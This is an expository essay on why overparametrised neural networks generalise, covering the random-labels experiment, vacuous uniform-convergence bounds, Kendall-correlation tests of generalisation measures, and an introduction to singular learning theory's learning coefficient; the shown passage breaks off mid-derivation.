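# Can singular learning theory and tensor programs explain the surprising behaviour of deep learning?

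## What is surprising about how neural networks generalise?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match a set of examples with known answers, such as photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "truck". Generalisation is how well the trained network does on data that played no part in its training, which is what matters in practice.

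Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, which is enough to memorise the examples, yet many still generalise well. The statistical theory of the time gave researchers no reason to expect this. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of this gap between theory and practice back to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996 and by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, but an experiment from 2016 made the gap hard to ignore.

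### A small network and how it learns

The smallest network in that experiment makes a convenient running example. Its input is a colour photograph of 28 by 28 pixels, which amounts to 2,352 numbers (three colour values per pixel). Its output is ten scores, one for each of ten classes such as airplane, dog and ship. In between sits one hidden layer of 512 units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the results, adds a constant offset, and passes the total on if it is positive and zero if it is not. The ten scores are weighted sums of those 512 numbers, again with offsets. In symbols:

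$$f(x;\theta) = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The parameters $\theta$ are the weights in $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets in $b_1$ and $b_2$, 1,209,866 in total. A layer is one such round of weighted sums, and the width of a hidden layer is its number of units, here 512. Deeper networks have more layers.

Different parameters can give the same function. For example, if you double the incoming weights and the offset of one hidden unit and halve its outgoing weights, every score stays the same.

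Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For classification, it is common to convert the ten scores into probabilities and take minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. The training loss $L_n(\theta)$ is the average of this loss over the $n$ training examples. Training error is a cruder measure, the share of training images for which the wrong class gets the top score. Test error is the same share on images held back from training.

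The starting weights come from a random draw, the initialisation. Then stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes over. At each step it picks a small random batch of training examples, computes the direction in parameter space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. Many practitioners add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and amounts to penalising the sum of squared weights. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, the general term for methods that discourage complicated fits.

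Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that experimenters know this procedure's exact update equation and can record every weight at every step. The procedure is still hard to understand because a million parameters interact nonlinearly with each other and with data that nobody knows how to characterise simply.

SGD ends with one setting of the parameters. A Bayesian learner ends with a weighting over all of them. It begins with a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the observed labels. Rescaled so that it adds up to one, the product is the posterior. With the logarithmic loss above it takes a neat form:

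$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \varphi(\theta)\, e^{-n L_n(\theta)}$$

Parameter settings with low training loss therefore gain weight exponentially relative to others as the amount of data grows. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network with a million parameters, so theorists use it as an idealised model of learning. How closely SGD matches it is a separate question.

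### What statisticians expected

Suppose someone trains the same kind of model on many independent training sets and looks at its predictions for one input $x$. For squared error, the expected test error splits into parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}\hat f(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) + \sigma^2$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained model, $f^*$ is the best possible prediction and $\sigma^2$ is noise in the answers. The squared term is the bias, the error that remains after averaging predictions over training sets because the model is too rigid. The variance is how much predictions shift from one training set to the next. A straight line through curved data has high bias and low variance, while a curve that bends to pass through every data point has low bias and high variance. As models get richer, bias falls and variance rises, so textbooks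 drew test error as a U-shaped curve that first drops and then climbs. On this view, a model that fits noisy data perfectly should be far up the right side of the U.

The equation holds for every model, but deep learning has cast doubt on the additional assumption that variance must keep rising as models grow.

A second line of theory aims at guarantees. For one model fixed in advance, training error is a fair estimate of test error. But training selects a model precisely because it fits this sample, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out, the remedy is to ask for a statement that covers every candidate at once, which goes by the name of uniform convergence. The classic results descend from work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives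 a version for yes/no classification. Let $N(k)$ be the largest number of different labellings that the models in a class can produce on any $k$ inputs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every model in the class satisfies

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big(\ln N(2n) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The gap depends on the richness of the class divided by the sample size. For example, a class might consist of rules that each draw a straight line across a plot of two measurements. These lines can label 100,000 points in about ten billion ways, but the logarithm of that number is only 23. With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root comes to 0.066, so a rule with 2% training error has at most about 9% test error. This guarantee is useful, and it holds whatever the data look like.

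Bounds of this kind are much weaker for networks. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a related bound in which the gap is at most a constant times $\sqrt{P \ln P / n}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters. For the example network and 50,000 images, the square root is about 18, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. So parameter counting had already failed before 2016. Researchers could still hope that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express, and that a bound for that part would be informative.

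### The random-labels experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and made a copy in which every training image has a random label, so a dog might be labelled a ship. The labels in the copy have no relation to the images, so no method trained on it can expect to beat 10% accuracy on new images. They then trained the same networks on both versions with the same optimiser and settings.

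Two of the networks were plain ones with one or three hidden layers of 512 units (the first is the running example). The others were small versions of AlexNet and Inception, two convolutional designs, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They trained Inception both with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. With all explicit regularisation off, the accuracies in per cent were:

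| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
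| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All the networks memorised the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the fraction, towards 90%. Evidently the networks learned the remaining signal while memorising the corrupted labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

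In the true-label columns, the plain networks generalise only moderately. Their test accuracy of 50% is five times better than chance but 50 points below their training accuracy. The three-layer network has more parameters than Inception and does far worse on new images, although both fit the training set perfectly. Across these networks, test error neither rises nor falls consistently with the number of parameters.

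Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisation explains why networks generalise on real data by training them with and without it. On CIFAR-10, Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy with weight decay and random cropping (training on shifted cuts of each image), and 85.75% with neither. For the example network, removing weight decay moved test accuracy from 50.39% to 50.51%. They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. "Neither necessary" seems a little strong given the ImageNet results, where removing every regulariser cut accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, a large loss even though chance is 0.1%. Regularisers were also poor at preventing memorisation. With weight decay and dropout (random silencing of units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of random labels. AlexNet was an exception, since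 it failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

### Why the bound becomes vacuous

If a network can produce every labelling of its $n$ training images, then $N(n) = 2^n$, and $N(2n)$ is at least as large. For $n = 50{,}000$, $\ln N(2n)$ is therefore at least 34,657, and the square root in the bound is at least 2.35. At best, the bound guarantees that test error is at most training error plus 2.35. This guarantee is vacuous because error cannot exceed 1, so it holds for any model.

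The calculation makes two simplifications, neither of which matters much. It applies a bound for yes/no labels to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for binary problems. It also assumes that the network can fit every labelling, which a few successful runs do not prove. Even if the network could fit only one labelling in a billion, the 34,657 would shrink by 21.

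The same conclusion follows without the formula. A uniform bound of this type uses one number for every model in the class and every source of data. On random labels, the example network had a training error of 0.66% and a test error of 89.39%, a gap of almost 89 points, so that number must be at least about 0.89. On the true labels, where training error was zero, the bound therefore permits a test error of 89%, which is practically chance. It cannot explain why the small network got half the test images right, or why Inception got 86% of them right.

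Restricting the class to networks that SGD can reach does not help, because SGD reached the memorising ones with the same settings. According to a reply under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the old measures would have fared better if the networks had needed perhaps a hundred times as many steps to fit random labels, or had failed to fit them at all. Uniform stability, an alternative that measures how much the trained model changes when one example changes, has the same problem, because it depends only on the algorithm and so has the same value for true and random labels.

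*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes a related argument about noise. If even the best possible rule errs on a share $q$ of cases, a model that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error and a test error of at least $q$. The gap between the two stays at $q$ or more however much data there is, so no bound on the gap that shrinks to zero with sample size can hold for such a model.

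### What survives

Zhang and colleagues did not refute a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a learner needs a simple class only for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, and that a learner without this guarantee may still do well on the sources that actually occur.

Bounds that depend on the data or on the particular solution also avoid this objection, because they can differ between training on true labels and training on random ones. Some use the margin, the amount by which the correct class outscores its rivals. PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior over parameters, fixed before training, and get looser as the trained distribution moves away from it. Researchers have obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for compressed versions of large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these bounds are tight only when the solutions that fit the data happen to be compressible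 under the chosen prior, so much of the explanation rests on an assumption about the data. Their objection seems right, but these bounds are still an improvement on a bound of 2.35.

Another commenter under the LessWrong post notes that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered PAC-Bayes, along with bounds that are tighter for simple subclasses than for complex ones. A theorist in 2016 could have concluded that SGD tends to find simple solutions and that the field had yet to find the right measure of simplicity. The obvious candidate, small weights, did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. In a linear model with more features than examples, infinitely many solutions fit exactly, and SGD started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a method of this kind had 1.2% test error without regularisation. Yet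 a different preprocessing of the images halved the test error while increasing the size of the weights (their norm) from about 220 to 390. Researchers later proposed many other measures, which had mixed results when tested.

### Two theories

Other regularities also need explaining. In grokking, test accuracy rises sharply long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as model size, data or training time increases. A scaling law is a power-law relation between test loss and model size, data or computation.

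The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning in models where different parameters can give the same function, as with the rescaled hidden unit above. According to SLT, which solutions the posterior favours depends on both how well a solution fits and the volume of good parameters around it.

Tensor programs are Greg Yang's formal language for neural computations, with theorems that describe how a network behaves as its width goes to infinity. They are used to study how training proceeds in large networks. In the example, this means working out what the hidden layer would do if it had five million units instead of 512, and how its initial weights and learning rate would have to change for it to keep learning.

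## What must a theory of generalisation account for?

Researchers who say that they have explained generalisation may have done any of four things, and it helps to keep these apart.

Researchers may have reproduced the behaviour in a toy model, a system simple enough to solve on paper, such as Zhang and colleagues' linear model of handwritten digits. A toy model can show that a few ingredients are enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the same ingredients produce it in a large network.

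Researchers may instead have found a quantity that rises and falls with test error. This quantity is useful for choosing between networks, but it could be a side effect of whatever causes good generalisation.

It is harder to derive a number before anyone measures it, for example that four times as much data will halve the test error. Someone who understands the cause should also be able to say how an intervention would change the outcome, such as how test error would change if you doubled the learning rate and left everything else alone.

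A measure can correlate closely with test error without explaining it. For example, the error on 10,000 images held back from training is an excellent estimate of any network's test error. But Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that this measurement is made after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

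### Published criteria

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven properties that a theory of test error should have. It also proposes a bound that depends on how much prior weight falls on parameter settings that fit the training set. The last column gives the paper's assessment of this bound, after more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets.

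| The predicted error should | For example | Their own bound |
|---|---|---|
| follow the complexity of the data | higher for CIFAR-10 than for handwritten digits, and higher still with corrupted labels | yes |
| follow the size of the training set | a power law whose exponent depends mostly on the dataset | yes |
| differ between architectures as the true error does | little change with parameter count once a network is large | yes, except for the effect of width |
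| differ between training methods as the true error does | batch size, learning rate, regularisation | out of scope |
| be close to the true error | at the very least below 100% | yes |
| be quick to compute | fast enough to help in choosing an architecture | promising |
| be rigorous | a theorem whose assumptions hold where people use it | promising |

These are the authors' own marks, of course, but nearly every row is something that an experiment can check.

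*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* adds two requirements. The same theory should explain both memorisation of random labels and generalisation from true ones, because the network and training procedure are the same in both cases. The theory should also not depend on features peculiar to one kind of system. For example, you can rescale the hidden units (ReLUs) in the running example without changing the function the network computes, but networks whose units lack this symmetry also generalise, so the symmetry cannot be the whole explanation.

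### Uniform convergence fails even for the networks SGD finds

A theory of generalisation should predict that error falls as the training set grows. Bounds that count parameters meet this requirement, although they are vacuous. After 2016, theorists replaced the parameter count with measures of the size of the learned weights, and the resulting bounds unexpectedly did worse on this requirement.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so each doubling of the data cut it by about a quarter. Two of the new bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, which is about 60% per doubling. Both bounds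 contain the distance that the weights travel from their starting values and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input). These quantities grew fast enough to outweigh the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. In a smaller example on the research group's blog, Locus Lab (2019) set the margin in the bounds to that of the median training example, and the bounds still mostly grew.

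Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any bound based on uniform convergence could do better. The obvious way to tighten such a bound is to shrink the class of models it covers, and they took this to its limit by keeping only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces. Their counterexample is a linear classifier simple enough to work through.

Each input has two parts. The first part, $x_1 = 2yu$, carries the signal, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part, $x_2$, is pure noise in $D$ dimensions, with variance $32/D$ in each, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which gives

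$$w_1 = \sum_i y_i\,x_{1,i} = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_i y_i\,x_{2,i}$$

On a new input, the signal contributes $2nu \cdot 2u = 4$ in favour of the correct label. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions, that standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about one new input in 25,000.

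On a training input, the noise adds about 32 to the score because $w_2$ contains a copy of that noise, so the score is about $4 + 32 = 36$. Reversing the sign of the noise in every example of the training set $S$, while keeping the signals and labels the same, gives a new set $S'$. The scores on $S'$ are about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

Because the noise is symmetric, $S'$ is exactly as likely a training set as $S$. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, some $S$ and its partner $S'$ both remain. The classifier trained on $S$ has almost zero test error but an error of 1 on $S'$. The bound must be at least as large as this gap, so it cannot be much below 1, even though every classifier in the class has a tiny test error.

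Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the trained network got all of them wrong. Its boundary bulged around each training point and ran between the spheres almost everywhere else. They conjecture that SGD in general finds solutions that are simple on a large scale and complicated close to the training data.

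The proof is limited to two-sided bounds, which also have to cover the harmless case where test error is far below the error on some sample. A purely one-sided bound could avoid this result, although Nagarajan and Kolter show that existing PAC-Bayes bounds do not. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports that later attempts at one-sided bounds have had little practical success. Training with weight decay could also change the result. The post concludes that a successful theory will have to stop relying on the worst case over a whole class of models and depend much more closely on the algorithm and the data. SLT and tensor programs do not rest on uniform convergence, so this result is not evidence against them.

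### Measures that correlate with generalisation

Even if a bound is numerically useless, the quantity inside it might still rank networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 networks. Their main experiment used convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three options for each gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. They aimed to stop training every network at the same training loss, because differences in that loss would otherwise have indicated which networks generalise best.

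To score a measure, they looked at pairs of networks and asked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap between test and training error. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the answers:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. But a measure can score well just by tracking one hyperparameter. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, so a measure that depended on depth but was otherwise random would reach $\tau = 0.362$. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. They averaged the results over all groups for each hyperparameter, then over all seven hyperparameters, to get a score called $\Psi$. The depth-based measure has a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

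| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm (sums over all routes through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
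| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best measure in these results was a form of sharpness, which depends on how little you have to change the weights, in the worst direction, before training error reaches 10%. Its $\tau$ of 0.484 means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The spectral bound ordered only about 23% correctly, and it correlated negatively with the gap for all seven hyperparameters. The path norm's $\tau$ is barely higher than the depth detector's, but its $\Psi$ is almost three times as high.

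Averages can also hide failures. The winning measure scored 0.824 when only depth varied and 0.148 when only dropout varied. An earlier version that did not account for the size of each weight scored −0.359 on dropout. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that, in a 2020 follow-up study, Dziugaite and colleagues found measures that track test error under some changes but fail badly under others, and argued for judging a measure by its worst case.

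None of this establishes causation. A higher learning rate might lead to flatter solutions that generalise better because they are flat, or it might produce flatness and good generalisation separately. Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by checking whether a measure is still informative about generalisation once you know the values of any one or two hyperparameters. The same sharpness measure performed best, but they describe their methods as only a small step towards identifying causes. They also studied only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets, without data augmentation, and did not systematically vary the amount or difficulty of the data.

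### A limit on every such measure

There is a mathematical reason to expect that no measure will work everywhere. Gastpar and colleagues consider any procedure that estimates test error from the training set and the trained model.

Suppose there are only 100 images in the world, and a network can produce every possible yes/no labelling of them. You train it on 50 of the images, and it fits them perfectly. It may have found the true function, so that its error over all 100 images is zero. Or the labels of the other 50 images may be coin flips, so that it gets about 25 of them wrong, an error of about 25% over all 100. The training set and the trained model can be identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error based only on them has to be the same. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points in either case.

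Gastpar and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If a class of models can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way, and the training set has $n \le d/2$ examples, then every estimator misses by about

$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

or more, roughly half the time, in at least one of the two kinds of case. With $n = d/2$ this is the 12.5 points of the example.

It helps to give the estimator a full description of the training algorithm as well, but there is a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its error can be estimated. Parity functions, which answer "yes" when an odd number of certain input bits are 1, are an example. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so an algorithm that is good at learning some parities will have zero error when the true function is one of them and 50% error otherwise. A small training set cannot always reveal which case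 applies. In a similar task with 11 labels, no estimator can get within 0.45 of the true error with probability above about 0.6, and a coin flip already does so with probability 0.5.

A particular bound could still be tight for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover, and about whether a bound needs to be tight in every case. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound either state which kinds of data it is meant for or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the problem. This seems like good advice for theories of generalisation too, because a theory that includes only the network and the training procedure, and not the data, cannot explain why test error is low.

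### Predictions instead of guarantees

Simon and colleagues instead want a "mechanics" of learning, modelled on physics, that accurately predicts average behaviour rather than bounding the worst case. They say such a theory should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the actual equations of training and eventually justifies any shortcuts. It should be mathematical and make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can confirm. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, hidden representations and final weights in one picture. They also want it to be intuitive, useful (for instance by reducing the need to tune hyperparameters) and explicit about where it fails.

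This list is harder to test theories against than Valle-Pérez and Louis's, because an experiment cannot easily show that a theory is not intuitive. But unlike theirs, it requires a theory to describe what happens inside the network. A formula could correctly predict the test error of every network without explaining what the hidden layers learned.

One sceptic responded in a series of LessWrong posts in 2026. *Quick Paper Review* examines Simon and colleagues' case and doubts its stronger claims. A later post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, argues that the random-labels experiment ended the optimism about classical theory. The post uses "deep learning theory" narrowly, to mean attempts to derive bounds from statistical learning theory that would explain how networks behave in practice. In the comments, the sceptic complains that the learning-mechanics programme has lowered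 its ambitions until it is no longer interesting. The sceptic thinks a theory that aims to explain large parts of deep learning should either offer a clearly new insight, as relativity did, or earn trust through interesting empirical results.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* followed a few days later. Its author had judged work on very wide networks mainly by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a limit in which hidden representations hardly change during training. The author then read about a longer tradition that includes mean-field theory (which tracks the distribution of a network's units rather than each unit separately) and tensor programs. This tradition led to the maximal update parametrisation (µP), a rule for carrying hyperparameters over from narrow networks to wide ones. The author now credits the tradition with cumulative progress and with predictions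 that held up in practice.

But the retraction is only partial. The author still regards the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter as damning for the older approaches, and sees nothing in mean-field theory or tensor programs that answers the puzzles they raised. So a theory can predict the effect of an intervention and still explain little about why networks generalise at all. In a comment on the same post, a defender of SLT similarly concedes that, although SLT provides a framework in which very large Bayesian models need not generalise poorly, showing that generalisation is possible does not explain why it happens.

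### Which phenomena matter?

Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. But some of the best-known puzzles come from such cases. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that three of these puzzles rarely turn up in real applications.

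They say that experiments on grokking mostly use small algorithmic datasets, and that the delay tends to shrink as the dataset grows. When they wrote, attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Researchers have produced grokking on other kinds of data by making the initial weights far larger than usual. The jump also looks striking partly because it is measured in accuracy, and it often looks less dramatic in plots of the loss.

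Double descent appears when you plot test error against the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure of a model's complexity. With suitable regularisation, including stopping training early, the peak in test error is no longer expected. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that this may be why the peak is generally absent from studies of how language and vision models improve with size.

Their third case is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do just as well if trained alone. They accept that the evidence for it is strong, but the original way to find such a subnetwork was to train the full network first, which removes the practical benefit. Attempts to find one before training have made limited progress.

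Jeffares and van der Schaar object to narrow hypotheses that explain only one curiosity, but they do not want researchers to abandon these topics. Grokking, for example, has led researchers to look for measures of progress that improve steadily while accuracy stands still, and double descent has prompted them to re-examine the trade-off between bias and variance. Jeffares and van der Schaar value the phenomena as stress tests for broad theories.

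The best reply is a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, though it responds to that post and not to Jeffares and van der Schaar. The commenter imagines physicists before the Second World War who want to understand the sun. They can solve the hydrogen atom almost exactly, but most materials are far more complicated. Toy cases, useful limits and better instruments each help them explain only a tiny fraction of what they observe, until they have enough pieces for a general theory. It would have been a mistake to give up on hydrogen because it was too simple.

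The post answers that physics had achieved much more by then. Spectral lines had shown that the sun contains hydrogen and helium, and the small loss of mass when hydrogen turns into helium had suggested where the sun's energy comes from. The post argues that deep learning theory in 2026 has scaling laws, which resemble the statistical regularities astronomers had found among stars, but only a very rudimentary idea of how SGD produces capable systems.

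This answer seems right about the state of the field, but it does not show that toy cases are useless. Hydrogen was a good toy case because its spectral lines also appear in sunlight. Grokking and double descent are likewise worth explaining if the explanation carries over to ordinary training. A good explanation should also explain why they are sometimes absent, so a theory of grokking ought to predict that the delay shrinks with more data, and a theory of double descent how much regularisation removes the peak.

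### The tests

The later sections judge SLT and tensor programs by these tests.

| Test | What a theory has to get right |
|---|---|
| True against random labels | Why the same network and training procedure can give 14% test error on true labels and 90% on random ones |
| Data and architecture | How test error changes with the difficulty and amount of data, and between architectures of similar size |
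| Delayed generalisation | When test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, for how long, and when the lag disappears |
| The error peak | Where test error peaks as models grow, and what removes the peak |
| Power-law loss | The exponent, derived from the data and the network instead of fitted to the curve |
| Feature learning | How hidden representations change during training, and when they stay almost fixed |
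| A prediction made in advance | A number, or the effect of an intervention, stated before anyone runs the experiment |

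## What does singular learning theory say?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a network generalises. SLT replaces it with the learning coefficient, λ, which depends on how much of the parameter space does almost as well as the best setting. Two networks with a million parameters each can have very different values of λ.

### Model, truth and prior

The theory needs a model, a true distribution and a prior $\varphi(\theta)$. The model gives the probability of each answer $y$ to an input $x$ under parameters $\theta$. The unknown true distribution generates the data. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, treats the model and the prior as candidates that somebody has made up, so neither has to be correct.

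Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss on new data and $L_n(\theta)$ the training loss. The excess loss is $K(\theta) = L(\theta) - L(\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is a best available setting. A model is regular for a given truth if there is only one best setting and the excess loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Otherwise it is singular.

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to see the difference:

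$$f(x) = a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x)$$

Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. Suppose the data come from $\tanh(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. One neuron can do this job alone, so the other is spare, and all of these settings compute the true function exactly:

- $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, with any value of $b_2$ (the second neuron has no output)
- $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, with any value of $a_2$ (the second neuron has no input)
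- $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 1$ (the neurons are copies and share the work)

Swapping the neurons gives more solutions, and so does flipping the signs of both weights of one neuron. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, because no amount of data can distinguish these settings. Each item in the list is a line in the four-dimensional parameter space, and some lines cross. For example, the first and third meet where $a_1 = b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$.

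The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the model's predictions. With this noise, its entries are

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\right]$$

If $a_2 = 0$, changing $b_2$ has no effect on $f$, so the row and column for $b_2$ contain only zeros. The matrix is then degenerate, meaning its determinant is zero.

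This breaks a standard approximation. For a regular model with $d$ parameters, statisticians replace $K$ near $\theta_0$ with a quadratic bowl. The posterior becomes a Gaussian whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in every direction, and its total weight (before rescaling) follows from

$$\int e^{-nK(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \varphi(\theta_0)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det J}}$$

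where $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $K$ at $\theta_0$. In the two-neuron example $\det J = 0$, so the right-hand side is infinite although the left-hand side is at most 1. The real posterior stays spread out along the lines however much data arrives.

The negative logarithm of the right-hand side grows like $\tfrac d2\log n$. This term is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which many statisticians use to choose between models. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that, in singular, overparametrised models, the BIC does not approximate the quantity it is meant to.

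### The learning coefficient

Instead of fitting a bowl, you can ask how much of the prior lies on settings with an excess loss of at most ε. Call this volume $V(\varepsilon)$. Watanabe's theory shows that, for small ε,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as you demand a better fit, so good settings are plentiful.

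Two examples show how this works. Each has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, with a uniform prior on the unit square $[0,1]^2$.

If the excess loss is $a^2 + b^2$, the settings with excess loss at most ε form a quarter of a disc with radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its area is $\pi\varepsilon/4$, which is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and $m = 1$. This model is regular, and λ is half the number of parameters.

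If the excess loss is $a^2b^2$, the condition is $ab \le \sqrt\varepsilon$. Every $b$ qualifies when $a$ is below $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and beyond that $b$ can go up to $\sqrt\varepsilon/a$. The area is therefore

$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt\varepsilon + \int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^{1}\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{a}\,da = \sqrt\varepsilon\,(1-\log\sqrt\varepsilon)$$

so λ = 1/2 and $m = 2$. For ε = 0.0001 this comes to 5.6% of the square, while the quarter disc covers less than 0.008% of it. The second case is also what a single neuron $a\tanh(bx)$ looks like when the true function is zero, apart from constant factors.

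For more complicated functions nobody can do the integral directly. Watanabe instead uses a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates $\theta = g(u)$ after which the excess loss is locally just a product of powers:

$$K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)| = b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$$

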